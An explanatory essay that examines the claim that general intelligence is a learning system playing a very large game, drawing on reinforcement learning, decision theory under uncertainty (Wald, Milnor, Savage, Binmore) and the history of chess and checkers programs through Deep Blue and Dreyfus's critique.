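# Is General Intelligence a Learning System Playing a Very Large Game?

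## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The game claim is that a general intelligence is a learning system playing a very large game. General intelligence is the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of task and setting, as people do, rather than only in one field such as chess or translation. In 1868 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared the world to a chessboard and the laws of nature to the rules of the game. A century and a half later, Isaac King wrote in a comment on an article in the newsletter Understanding AI that the real world, like chess, follows rules, which are the laws of physics. In the years between, mathematicians gave the word "game" an exact meaning and engineers built programs that learn to win. The game claim combines these ideas.

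### Three readings

People who accept or reject the game claim often have different statements in mind.

The representation reading is that any goal-directed behaviour, from tying a shoe to running a hospital, can be described as play in a formal game. Legg and Hutter (2007) come close to this view in *Universal Intelligence*, where they describe a coin-guessing game in their notation and add that almost any test or problem one can think of fits the same form.

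The method reading is an engineering prediction that scaling up the learning methods that master games would yield general intelligence. The physics reading is that the universe itself is a very large game, with physical configurations as states and physical laws as rules.

A person can accept any of these readings without accepting the others. Chess shows how the representation reading differs from the method reading. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backward, but that no machine could finish the calculation. So a game can have a complete written description, and even a known procedure for perfect play, but no perfect player. Mastering one game also doesn't make a system general. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess,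 the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it.

The method reading could also be true on its own. A program trained on thousands of games might become good at law and cooking even if nobody ever managed to write either down as a scored game. The physics reading could be true without the method reading, because a universe with definite states and fixed laws might be far too big for any part of it to learn to play well. Such a universe would also lack a winning condition, since nothing in an equation of motion marks a configuration as a win. The representation reading doesn't depend on physics. Legg and Hutter's coin game, for example, lists the probability of each result without describing how coins fly.

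### The terms, in a corridor of three cells

Formally, a game consists of players, states, the moves available in each state, payoffs, and rules that determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and the players' moves. Shannon chose chess for his machine partly because the allowed moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, use different names for nearly the same list. The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them with observations and rewards. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places every entity outside the agent in the environment, so the definition includes a boundary between the two.

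A state is a description of the situation that is complete enough, together with the rules, to give the chances of whatever follows. A photograph of a chessboard is not a state, because it leaves out information that the rules depend on. Shannon's list for a chess "position" adds whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides castling), the last move (which decides whether a pawn may capture *en passant*), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which decides one kind of draw). His list is still not quite complete, because for simplicity he ignored the draw by threefold repetition. In Go, the superko rule bars a player from recreating any earlier board, so the legality of a move depends on the whole game so far, as *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) makes explicit. Putting the history into the state always solves this problem in principle,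 but it makes the number of states much larger.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. It may include chance, as when a player picks a legal move at random. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates general policies, which may use the whole history, from Markov policies, which use only the current state. If the rules and rewards depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time, some Markov policy is as good as any other policy.

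A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to maximise the long-run total. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step for good. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much future rewards count. This is usually set by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 now if it is ten steps ahead, and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

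Now take a corridor of three cells: first, middle and last. The agent can step left or right, and a step left from the first cell leaves it where it is. Entering the last cell brings a reward of 1 and ends the game. All other steps bring 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a cell is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect from there, and it obeys an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

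$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + 0.9\, V(s') \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present cell, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the cell that the action leads to. From the middle cell, a step right brings 1 at once, so its value is 1. From the first cell, a step right brings nothing and leads to a cell worth 1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left from the middle would be worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which confirms that the best policy is to go right everywhere. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step does worse, with an expected total of about 0.79 from the middle cell and 0.65 from the first. (Legg and Hutter discount the very next reward too. That rescales the values and leaves the best moves alone.)

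The agent in this corridor has full observation because it can see which cell it is in. Under partial observation, an agent receives only signals that depend on the state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the fully observed model, the Markov decision process, to Bellman in 1957 and its partially observed generalisation to Åström in 1965. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the hidden state of the world, the observation, and the agent's own internal record. Full observation is the special case in which all three coincide. Chess is close to fully observed, since both players see every move. Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which neither player sees the other's pieces, is partially observed.

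A player can know the rules of a game without seeing its full state. *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a game of complete information as one whose players know the rules and each other's payoffs. Poker players usually know both but cannot see each other's cards.

The corridor has one player. Decision theorists call such a problem a game against nature, where the other "player" is the state of the world, which has no aims. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied criteria for playing such games. *A Note on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents one such game as a two-by-two table, in which a person chooses between two actions and "Nature" may be in either of two conditions.

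The value of a position can depend on whether the other side has aims. If a door between the middle and last cells jams at random on half of all tries, the agent keeps pushing, and the middle cell is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.91. The middle cell is worth nothing if a second agent holds the door and gains by keeping it shut. When other agents are present, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Ding notes that the goal may then change from finding a maximum to finding an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no player gains by changing only its own.

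### How large known games are

The corridor has three states. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if reflections and rotations of a position count as the same position, according to *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Nobody can list every legal chess position, so the best figure for how many there are is a statistical estimate. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) built a numbered set of about $8.7 \times 10^{45}$ positions that is certain to include every legal one, then drew two million at random. With help from other programmers, he settled each case by either finding a game that leads to the position or proving that none does. About one in eighteen was legal, and the margin of error on the final estimate is under one per cent. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams*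 (2021) explains that Shannon's 1950 estimate of $10^{43}$ was rough because it left out captures and promotions and included pawn arrangements that cannot occur.

The number of legal Go positions on the standard board is known exactly. A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches an empty point, and Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, found about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$ such positions. The computation took more than 250,000 hours of processor time.

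There are far more possible games than positions, because a game is a path through positions. On a Go board of two points by two, there are 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games. Shannon's figure for chess, $10^{120}$, also counts games. He assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn, which gives roughly 1,000 ways for White and Black to move once each, and 40 such pairs in a typical game. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) treats the result as an estimated lower bound on the number of endpoints in the full tree of play. Shannon added that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. The arithmetic gives about $10^{106}$ years, so his bound is correct but far too low.

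These numbers show how large "very large" is, but they are a poor measure of difficulty. A wall of 566 light switches has more states than Go has legal positions, yet a child can play perfectly if the goal is to turn them all on. The size of the world is therefore a weaker objection to the game claim than it seems. The stronger objections are about whether the world has the parts of a game at all.

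### The corridor with one part missing

Suppose first that the agent does not know the rules. It sees the cells and receives the reward, but it does not know what "left" and "right" do. It can no longer work out the 0.9 beforehand, so it has to try moves and lose reward on the bad ones. Reinforcement learning is meant for this situation, where the agent cannot plan before it has experience. Murphy describes the environment's probabilities as usually unknown, and Legg and Hutter describe an agent that keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and discards those that its observations contradict.

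In the next version, the agent knows the rules again but can't see which cell it is in. It knows only that it is equally likely to be in the first cell or the middle one, so its expected total is 0.95. It steps right. If it gets no reward, it must have started in the first cell and now be in the middle one. Not seeing its position doesn't lower its expected total here, because right is the best move in both cells, but it would in a corridor where the best moves differed. When the state is hidden, a policy that uses only the present observation can fail, and the agent then has to use its history instead.

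A state missing from the list is a different kind of ignorance. Suppose the middle cell has a side door into a yard that isn't on the list. An agent that divides all its probability among the three cells has none left for the yard, and further calculation over those cells can't add it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the standard definition, which starts from a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. If the set of states is incomplete, the values 1 and 0.9 are no longer totals over everything that can happen.

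Without a reward, the game still has its cells, moves and rules, but no move is better than another. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. In Murphy's picture of a small agent in a big world, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal. This supplies the reward that the mathematics requires but doesn't explain where the goal came from.

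Finally, suppose the agent is part of the corridor. Its controller lies on the floor of the middle cell, and stepping there may knock a wire loose. The figure of 0.9 depended on the agent still following its original policy when it reached the middle. Now the state has to include the agent's own workings, and a move can change the policy that produced it. The definitions began by separating the agent from its environment, and that separation no longer holds.

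These are the main objections to the game claim, and they apply to its three readings to different degrees. Unknown rules are barely a problem for the representation reading, since someone can describe a game that its player does not yet know. A missing reward is a serious problem for that reading. The loose wire objection is strongest against the physics reading, in which every player is made of the same material as the board.

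## 1868 to 1954: nature as the other player

### Huxley's chessboard and Hutton's reply

Huxley made his comparison in a lecture to the South London Working Men's College, where he was principal. If everyone's life and fortune depended on winning a game of chess, he reasoned, people would think it a basic duty to learn the moves. Life does depend on a game, and a far harder one, whose pieces are "the phenomena of the universe". Huxley (1868), in *A Liberal Education and Where to Find It*, therefore defined education as learning the rules of this game. He put people and their ways under the laws of nature too, so a player has to study society as well as physics. (The physicist Richard Feynman later used chess more narrowly, as an image of how physicists infer laws from what they observe.)

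Huxley also explained how someone could learn the game without a teacher. He imagined a grown man placed alone in the world, like Adam. The man would start learning within five minutes, because pleasure and pain would steer him toward some acts and away from others. In modern terms, this is reinforcement learning by someone who doesn't know the rules. Huxley thought it was a harsh way to learn. Punishment comes as "the blow without the word", so the learner has to work out what he did wrong. He is punished as severely for ignorance as for disobedience, and he can't learn from a fatal mistake. On this account, schools exist to warn children about the rules before they break them.

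The other player in Huxley's game is hidden, fair and patient, but never overlooks a mistake. Huxley recalled a picture by the artist Retzsch in which Satan plays chess with a man for his soul, and he replaced Satan with a calm angel who would rather lose than win. In *Professor Huxley's Hidden Chess Player*, published in The Spectator on 11 January 1868, R. H. Hutton thought the famous chess-playing Automaton would be a better substitute than the angel, because the moves of Huxley's player follow fixed laws and do not depend on who the opponent is. The difference matters for strategy, because Satan wants the man to lose and the angel wants him to win, while an automaton has no preference.

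Hutton's main objection was to how Huxley's game is scored. Huxley had told his audience that lying and stealing bring evil consequences as surely as putting a hand in the fire. Blinderman and Joyce (1998), in *Liberal Education*, describe this as treating morality as a kind of scientific law. Hutton thought this was false, because someone who discovers a new secret of physical nature will probably gain power and fame, while someone who sees further than his neighbours in morals will probably be neglected for it. He held that the average morality of the day is enough for worldly success, and that a sensitive conscience only gets in the way. The best move in a life may therefore lead straight to checkmate, and Hutton's example was Christ. He allowed that Huxley could count spiritual gains as part of the game, but thought this would destroy the metaphor, since the first player to be checkmated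 might then have won the most.

Huxley was right that it is possible to learn from consequences alone in a world with stable regularities, and Hutton was right that the rules do not settle what counts as winning. But Hutton's claim that a different way of scoring destroys the comparison seems too strong. In losing chess, the pieces move much as usual but each player tries to get rid of them all, and it is still a game. A saint who courts defeat could likewise be playing for different payoffs, which come from the saint rather than from the world.

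### A score made from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct payoffs from a player's own preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory as a field. They considered a person choosing among gambles with known odds. In the usual modern statement, the theory has four axioms:

- The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
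- If the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the person likes A at least as much as C.
- If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

A person who satisfies these axioms chooses as though each outcome had a number, its utility, and the aim were to get the highest average utility. For example, suppose a chess player gives a win a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0. If the player finds a guaranteed draw exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, the draw has a utility of 0.6. For a player who needs only a draw to become world champion, a draw has a utility of nearly 1, even though the tournament awards only half a point for it.

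This is a good reply to the worry that life has no score. It works for Hutton's saint as well as for a social climber, provided that each has consistent preferences and that the description of an outcome includes whatever each cares about. But it supports the representation reading more than the method reading, because the theorem derives a score from preferences that a person already has. Huxley's Adam is still finding out what he likes, so he has no finished set of preferences from which to calculate a score.

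### A careless opponent or a cunning one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known odds, as in a casino, but scientists usually have to act without knowing the odds. In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity are both special cases of a general decision problem, according to the encyclopedia entry *Decision theory*. He later treated that problem as a game in which nature's "move" is the true state of affairs and the statistician's move is a policy for turning data into action. The statistician's loss depends on both moves.

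Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a shipment after testing one item. In a sound shipment 90 per cent of the items work, in a faulty one 40 per cent, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1. Always accepting gives a loss of 0 on a sound shipment and 1 on a faulty one. Accepting only when the tested item works gives an expected loss of 0.1 on a sound shipment and 0.4 on a faulty one. Wald's minimax rule is to choose the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest, which of these two is trusting the test. Rejecting 3 shipments in 13 at random and trusting the test for the rest is better still, because the expected loss is then about 0.31 whether the shipment is sound or faulty.

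Poker players randomise for a similar reason, so that nobody can exploit their habits, but a shipment isn't trying to exploit anyone. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, described this difference in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by contrasting two devils. The Manichaean devil is a cunning opponent who will change tactics to win. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of human ignorance. Nature may be very hard to read, but it does not change its methods when somebody starts to read it. Wiener concluded that a chess player has to guard against their worst moments, whereas scientists can live by their best ones, since nature won't take advantage of their errors.

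This corrects Huxley's remark that the hidden player never overlooks a mistake. A gas leak harms whoever ignores it, but it does not seek out careless people. Wiener's contrast is less clear where the environment adapts. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug that doctors keep prescribing, so they respond to how doctors prescribe, though they have no intentions. Other people, whom Huxley included in his game, can be as cunning as any devil.

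The minimax rule is much harder to justify without an opponent who is trying to beat the player. Suppose one act gives a certain payoff of 1, and another gives 0 in one state and 100 in another. A player who guards against the worst case takes the 1, and would still take it if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. That caution is sensible if an enemy chooses the state, but very timid if the state is tomorrow's weather.

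### Four acts, four states and four answers

Milnor put the problem into one small table. He had just finished his undergraduate degree and was starting a doctorate on knots, according to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020). In the table, the player chooses an act (a row) and the true state of nature fixes the column, but the player has no probabilities for the states. The four columns on the right show how each act does under a different rule.

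| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Midpoint of best and worst | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **1.25** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | **1** |

A player who treats the states as equally likely, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, chooses the first act, while one who follows Wald and looks for the best worst case chooses the second.

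*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in February 1951. The player scores each act by giving its best payoff a weight of $\alpha$, which represents optimism, and its worst payoff a weight of $1 - \alpha$. The four acts then score $2\alpha$, 1, $4\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so the third act wins whenever $\alpha$ is above 1/4. The table uses $\alpha = 1/2$.

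The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimising regret, which is the gap between the player's payoff and the highest payoff any act would have brought in the same state. In state 2 the best payoff is 4, so the first act has a regret of 2 there. A player who follows this rule chooses the fourth act, whose regret is never above 1.

So four defensible rules pick four different acts. If Retzsch's Satan chose the column, he would choose state 3, where no act yields more than 1 and only the second yields that much, so the player's best choice would be the second act. If Huxley's angel chose, the player could take the third act and trust the angel to choose state 2. In both cases, the opponent's aims determine the best act. Nature has no aims, so calling it a player helps us set up the table but doesn't settle which act to choose.

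Three of the rules are versions of a single formula. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* sorts an act's payoffs from worst to best, multiplies each by a fixed weight for its rank and adds up the results. Equal weights give Laplace's rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives Wald's. Choosing a rule then means choosing weights, which the table does not determine.

Milnor hoped to narrow the field by listing ten reasonable requirements, but each of the four rules breaks at least one, as changes to his own table show. Splitting state 2 into two states with the same payoffs, say rain in the morning and rain in the afternoon, changes the totals for the four acts to 7, 5, 8 and 7. The equal-weights player then switches from the first act to the third, although nothing in the world has changed. Adding a fifth act that pays 0, 0, 0 and 3 moves the regret minimiser from the fourth act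 to the first, even though the new act has the largest regret of all and the player doesn't want it. Giving the player an extra 5 in states 3 and 4, whichever act they choose, can't make one act better than another, but it moves Wald's player from the second act to the first, and a Hurwicz player with equal weights from the third to the first.

Critics have pressed hardest on the splitting of states, because how finely to divide the world looks arbitrary. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection counts against every plausible rule, and his proof is short. Someone with no idea which of two states is true should be indifferent between an act that pays (2, 1) and one that pays (1, 2). If splitting a state makes no difference, that person should also be indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Reordering the states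 can't matter either, so (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1). It follows that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1). But the latter is better in the second state and no worse anywhere. (The proof also assumes that preferences are transitive and that adding an option doesn't change how a person ranks the old ones.)

Gustafsson resolves the conflict by giving up the idea that the division into states is irrelevant. He considers a principled way of dividing them, in which two states are distinct if some possible act would turn out differently in them. He concedes that this would probably make the number of states enormous. This matters a good deal for the game claim, because a player with no probabilities needs the right list of states to work out which move is best, and that list may depend on every act that anyone could possibly perform.

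### Savage's theorem

Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a player with sufficiently consistent preferences already acts as though the states had probabilities. This approach differed from asking what a player should do without them.

In his example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and a cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Suppose each good egg in the omelette is worth 1, a ruined omelette is worth 0, and having to wash a saucer subtracts 0.2. If $p$ is the probability that the egg is rotten, using the bowl is worth $6(1-p)$ on average, using the saucer is worth $5.8-p$, and throwing the egg away is worth 5. The cook should use the bowl when $p$ is below 4 per cent, use the saucer when $p$ is between 4 and 80 per cent, and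 throw the egg away when $p$ is above 80 per cent.

Savage's theorem instead derives $p$ and the utilities from the cook's choices. It starts with a set of states, a set of consequences, and a preference ranking over acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states. Under the main axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever the egg is rotten, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it is good. Other axioms require that the ranking be complete and transitive, that the value of a consequence not depend on the state, and that the cook's view of which event is more likely not depend on the size of the prize. A cook who satisfies all the axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities, which needn't match anyone else's.

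The list of states must be infinite, because one of Savage's axioms requires that the player be able to divide the states into events as unlikely as anyone pleases. A coin supplies such events, since each further toss halves the probability of an unbroken run of heads. If a cook would rather bet that an egg is rotten than bet on six heads in a row, but would rather bet on five heads in a row than on the rotten egg, then $p$ must be between 1/64 and 1/32. Comparisons with longer runs narrow the range further, which is how the theorem turns a ranking into exact numbers.

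The theorem needs a complete list, even if the list is infinite. It also needs preferences over acts that nobody could carry out, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. Savage's probabilities close the gap in Milnor's table, because a player who has them can choose the act with the highest expected payoff. But they don't help if an egg turns out to be hard-boiled and the cook never considered that possibility.

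### Looking before leaping

Savage knew this, and restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. He explained the restriction with two proverbs, as the game theorist Ken Binmore recounts in *Making decisions in large worlds*. In a small world a person can always follow the proverb "Look before you leap", but in a large world there are some bridges that nobody can cross until they come to them. Savage called it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. Always looking before leaping would mean choosing one policy now, in every detail, for the whole of one's life. He added that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

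Chess complicates a simple division between games and life. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls a game a small world "almost by definition", since its description includes everything that can happen. Savage meant a world that a person could actually think through, so chess is small in Binmore's sense but not in his. More computing power helps when someone can list everything that could happen but can't think it all through, but it doesn't obviously help when nobody can make the list.

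Later Bayesians hold that rational learning consists of updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. Binmore thinks they ignored the work that Savage expected a player to do first. On his reading, the player imagines every possible course of events, asks what she would believe after each, and adjusts these beliefs until they are consistent. Only then can she calculate a single set of starting probabilities from them. Applying Bayes' rule after that is routine calculation, because she has already considered every surprise. Savage adjusted his own judgments in this way, changing his answers to a set of choices after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

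In a large world the player can't finish this work. Binmore gives the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Isaac Newton as examples. He writes that nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds near that of light don't simply add up. Biologists have since made the stronger argument that nobody could list all the uses of an object, even in principle.

Savage tried to deal with large worlds in the second half of his book, and Binmore reports that those who know that half exists usually judge it a failure. Binmore's own proposal is for a player who has just been surprised. She keeps her old probabilities for the events she had considered, and gives each new event a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest old event that lies wholly inside the new one, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it.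 If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion, white has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The player then evaluates bets with a weighted average of the two. Equal weights give 1/3, and a cautious player's weights give less. The theory doesn't fix the weights, which leaves her much the same freedom as Hurwicz's rule did.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave a different answer in a 2013 paper on "reverse Bayesianism". They build states out of acts and consequences, so that each state assigns a consequence to every act. Two acts and two consequences give four conceivable states. Discovering a third consequence makes nine, and discovering a third act instead makes eight. Under their axioms, a player who makes such a discovery keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose the cook thinks the egg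 is 97 per cent likely to be fresh and 3 per cent likely to be rotten, then realises it could be hard-boiled and gives that 1 per cent. The other figures fall to 96.03 and 2.97 per cent, which keeps their ratio the same.

This gives a player a way to add a new possibility but not a way to decide how probable it is. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also objected in 2021 that the old odds shouldn't always stay the same. If the cook thinks of hard-boiled eggs because there was a picnic last month, the picnic also makes a rotten egg more likely relative to a fresh one. A defender can split this into two steps, first adding the possibility while keeping the old odds, then updating on the picnic as evidence. That works when the cook can separate the new idea from the evidence that came with it, which isn't always easy.

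In later work, Karni and Vierø let a player expect surprises by adding a consequence that means roughly "something I can't yet describe", with its own probability and utility. This makes the list of consequences formally complete, but the utility of an outcome that nobody can describe is hard to defend as more than a guess. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni similarly argued that people who try to weigh all the distant effects of an act have not thought of many of those effects in any detail, and so have little basis for a precise expected value.

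This problem is most serious for the representation reading, because a formal game needs its states specified at the start. The method reading is easier to defend, because Huxley's Adam learned without a list of states. A learner can deal with situations as they arise and revise its picture of the world after each surprise. Savage's restriction applies to a player who wants to decide everything beforehand. But a learner has to survive a surprise to learn from it, and Huxley had already pointed out that in nature, a student who fails is exterminated.

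## 1950 to 1997: chess programs and the objection that life has no rule book

### Why researchers started with chess

A computer that loses at chess can start another game, so its programmers can let it fail. Shannon had other reasons for choosing chess in 1950. Its moves and goal are clear, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and turns suit a digital machine. People also believed that playing chess well takes thought, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by thinking. Shannon hoped that solving chess would open the way to other problems, such as translating languages and orchestrating a melody. In *Apology for Video Games Research*, the games researcher Togelius (2022) adds that chess was also socially respectable.

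### How a program looks ahead

Shannon proposed a program that would score a position with a formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The program then looks ahead using minimax, which assumes that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first of its three moves.

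Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has checked all three replies to the first move and found that the move guarantees White +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it checks gives −7. It can reject the second move without checking the other two replies, because Black already has a reply that leaves White worse off than the first move would. If the first reply to the third move also gives less than +1, the program scores five positions instead of nine.

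The saving grows quickly with depth. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of legal moves in chess at about 35. Looking four turns ahead, two for each side, gives $35^4$, or 1,500,625, final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the fewest that alpha-beta has to score, which it achieves if it always tries the best move first. For $W$ moves a turn and an even depth $D$, the number is

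$$2W^{D/2} - 1 = 2 \times 35^2 - 1 = 2{,}449$$

That is about one six-hundredth of the work, so a program can search almost twice as deep with the same effort. No program can order its moves perfectly, because a program that could would not need to search. But trying captures first helps a lot, because a capture often refutes a bad move.

Searching to any fixed depth still causes mistakes. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting pawns in the way. A program that searches eight turns ahead reaches a position where four pawns are gone and the queen is still on the board, and it scores that position as if the queen had been saved.

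### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon thought his design's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on this problem with checkers, whose simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel gave the program the rules and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each one mattered.

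One version stored positions with the scores its search had given them. If a search three turns deep ended at a stored position whose score also came from looking three turns ahead, the new score in effect came from looking six turns ahead. The program could also play both sides, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. It also needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another winning position, so a program that only recognises such positions may never finish the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for each turn of delay, much as the discount factor does in the corridor.

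Samuel also had to tell the program that losing pieces is bad. If he reversed the sign on piece losses, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Samuel decided what counted as winning, and the program learned how to do it. He said the rules should be definite and known, but acknowledged that many problems of economic importance have no such rules. A program could in principle learn the rules as well (later ones do), but he thought that complication could wait. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a much stronger program with alpha-beta pruning that still couldn't outplay the masters.

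### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, 3.5–2.5. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could look about 12 turns ahead, and further along forcing lines. Its scoring formula covered more than 8,000 features of a position.

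Extra speed explains little of the improvement between the matches. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) estimated that after pruning, Deep Blue had only four or five moves to consider at each turn. Even so, doubling its speed let it see less than one turn further. They credited most of the improvement to added chess knowledge, and Campbell and colleagues say the team spent the vast majority of its time between matches on the scoring formula. Some of the new features addressed specific faults in the 1996 games. Deep Blue itself did not learn about its opponent as it played, according to Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*.

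So the people at IBM did much of the learning. The match is strong evidence that search and hand-tuned knowledge can master a very hard game, but weak evidence for the method reading, which is about systems that learn for themselves. The result also depended partly on nerves. Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed was a draw.

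The result still embarrassed some forecasters. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) admitted telling his students just a year earlier that a computer would need many more years to challenge the best players. On the NewsHour, people faced the choice that Shannon had predicted. Friedel reported Kasparov's view that performance is what counts, and that nobody should call a move intelligent while a curtain hides the player, then call it number crunching when the curtain opens to show a computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was willing to judge by performance but wanted to see it outside chess.

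### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus had criticised AI research since *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* lists among his main works. His case against treating life as a game has roughly these premises:

1. The rules of a game settle beforehand which facts are relevant. In chess it matters which square a knight is on, but not how much the knight weighs.
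2. Nothing settles this beforehand in everyday life, where almost any fact can turn out to matter.
3. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would need a further rule for when and how to apply it, and so on without end.
4. People do cope with everyday situations, so their understanding must at some point rest on something other than rules.

He concluded that a machine working only from explicit rules cannot do what people do, however fast it is. One of his examples was betting on a horse race. The horse's age and past results usually matter, but sometimes the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner decides the race. A programmer can add both of these factors to the rules, but there will always be others that the rules leave out.

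Shannon had noticed something similar in chess. He wrote that a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, whereas a computer must be given an exact and completely explicit description that includes all the special cases.

Many AI researchers had little patience with Dreyfus. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert complains in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (The Daily Papert) that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

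I think the third premise is the weakest, because a computer does not need a rule for applying its lowest-level rules. Deep Blue's move generator was an eight-by-eight array of circuits, laid out like a chessboard, and it produced legal moves because engineers had wired it to. So the regress of rules ends in a machine, as it does in a brain. But this does not refute the second premise, since the engineers could build that array only because they already knew everything that determines whether a move is legal.

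On the NewsHour, Dreyfus said that the body is part of what ends the regress in people. We understand that we move forward more easily than backward, and that insults make us angry, without first learning these things as facts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that people talk about intuition when they don't know how something works, and that we would be impressed by Deep Blue's intuition too if we didn't know how it worked. The history of alpha-beta gives him some support. *Alpha Beta* quotes McCarthy's observation that human players prune in this way, yet Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers failed to notice it. So something people do but can't describe may still have a description, though one such case doesn't show that all of common sense has one.

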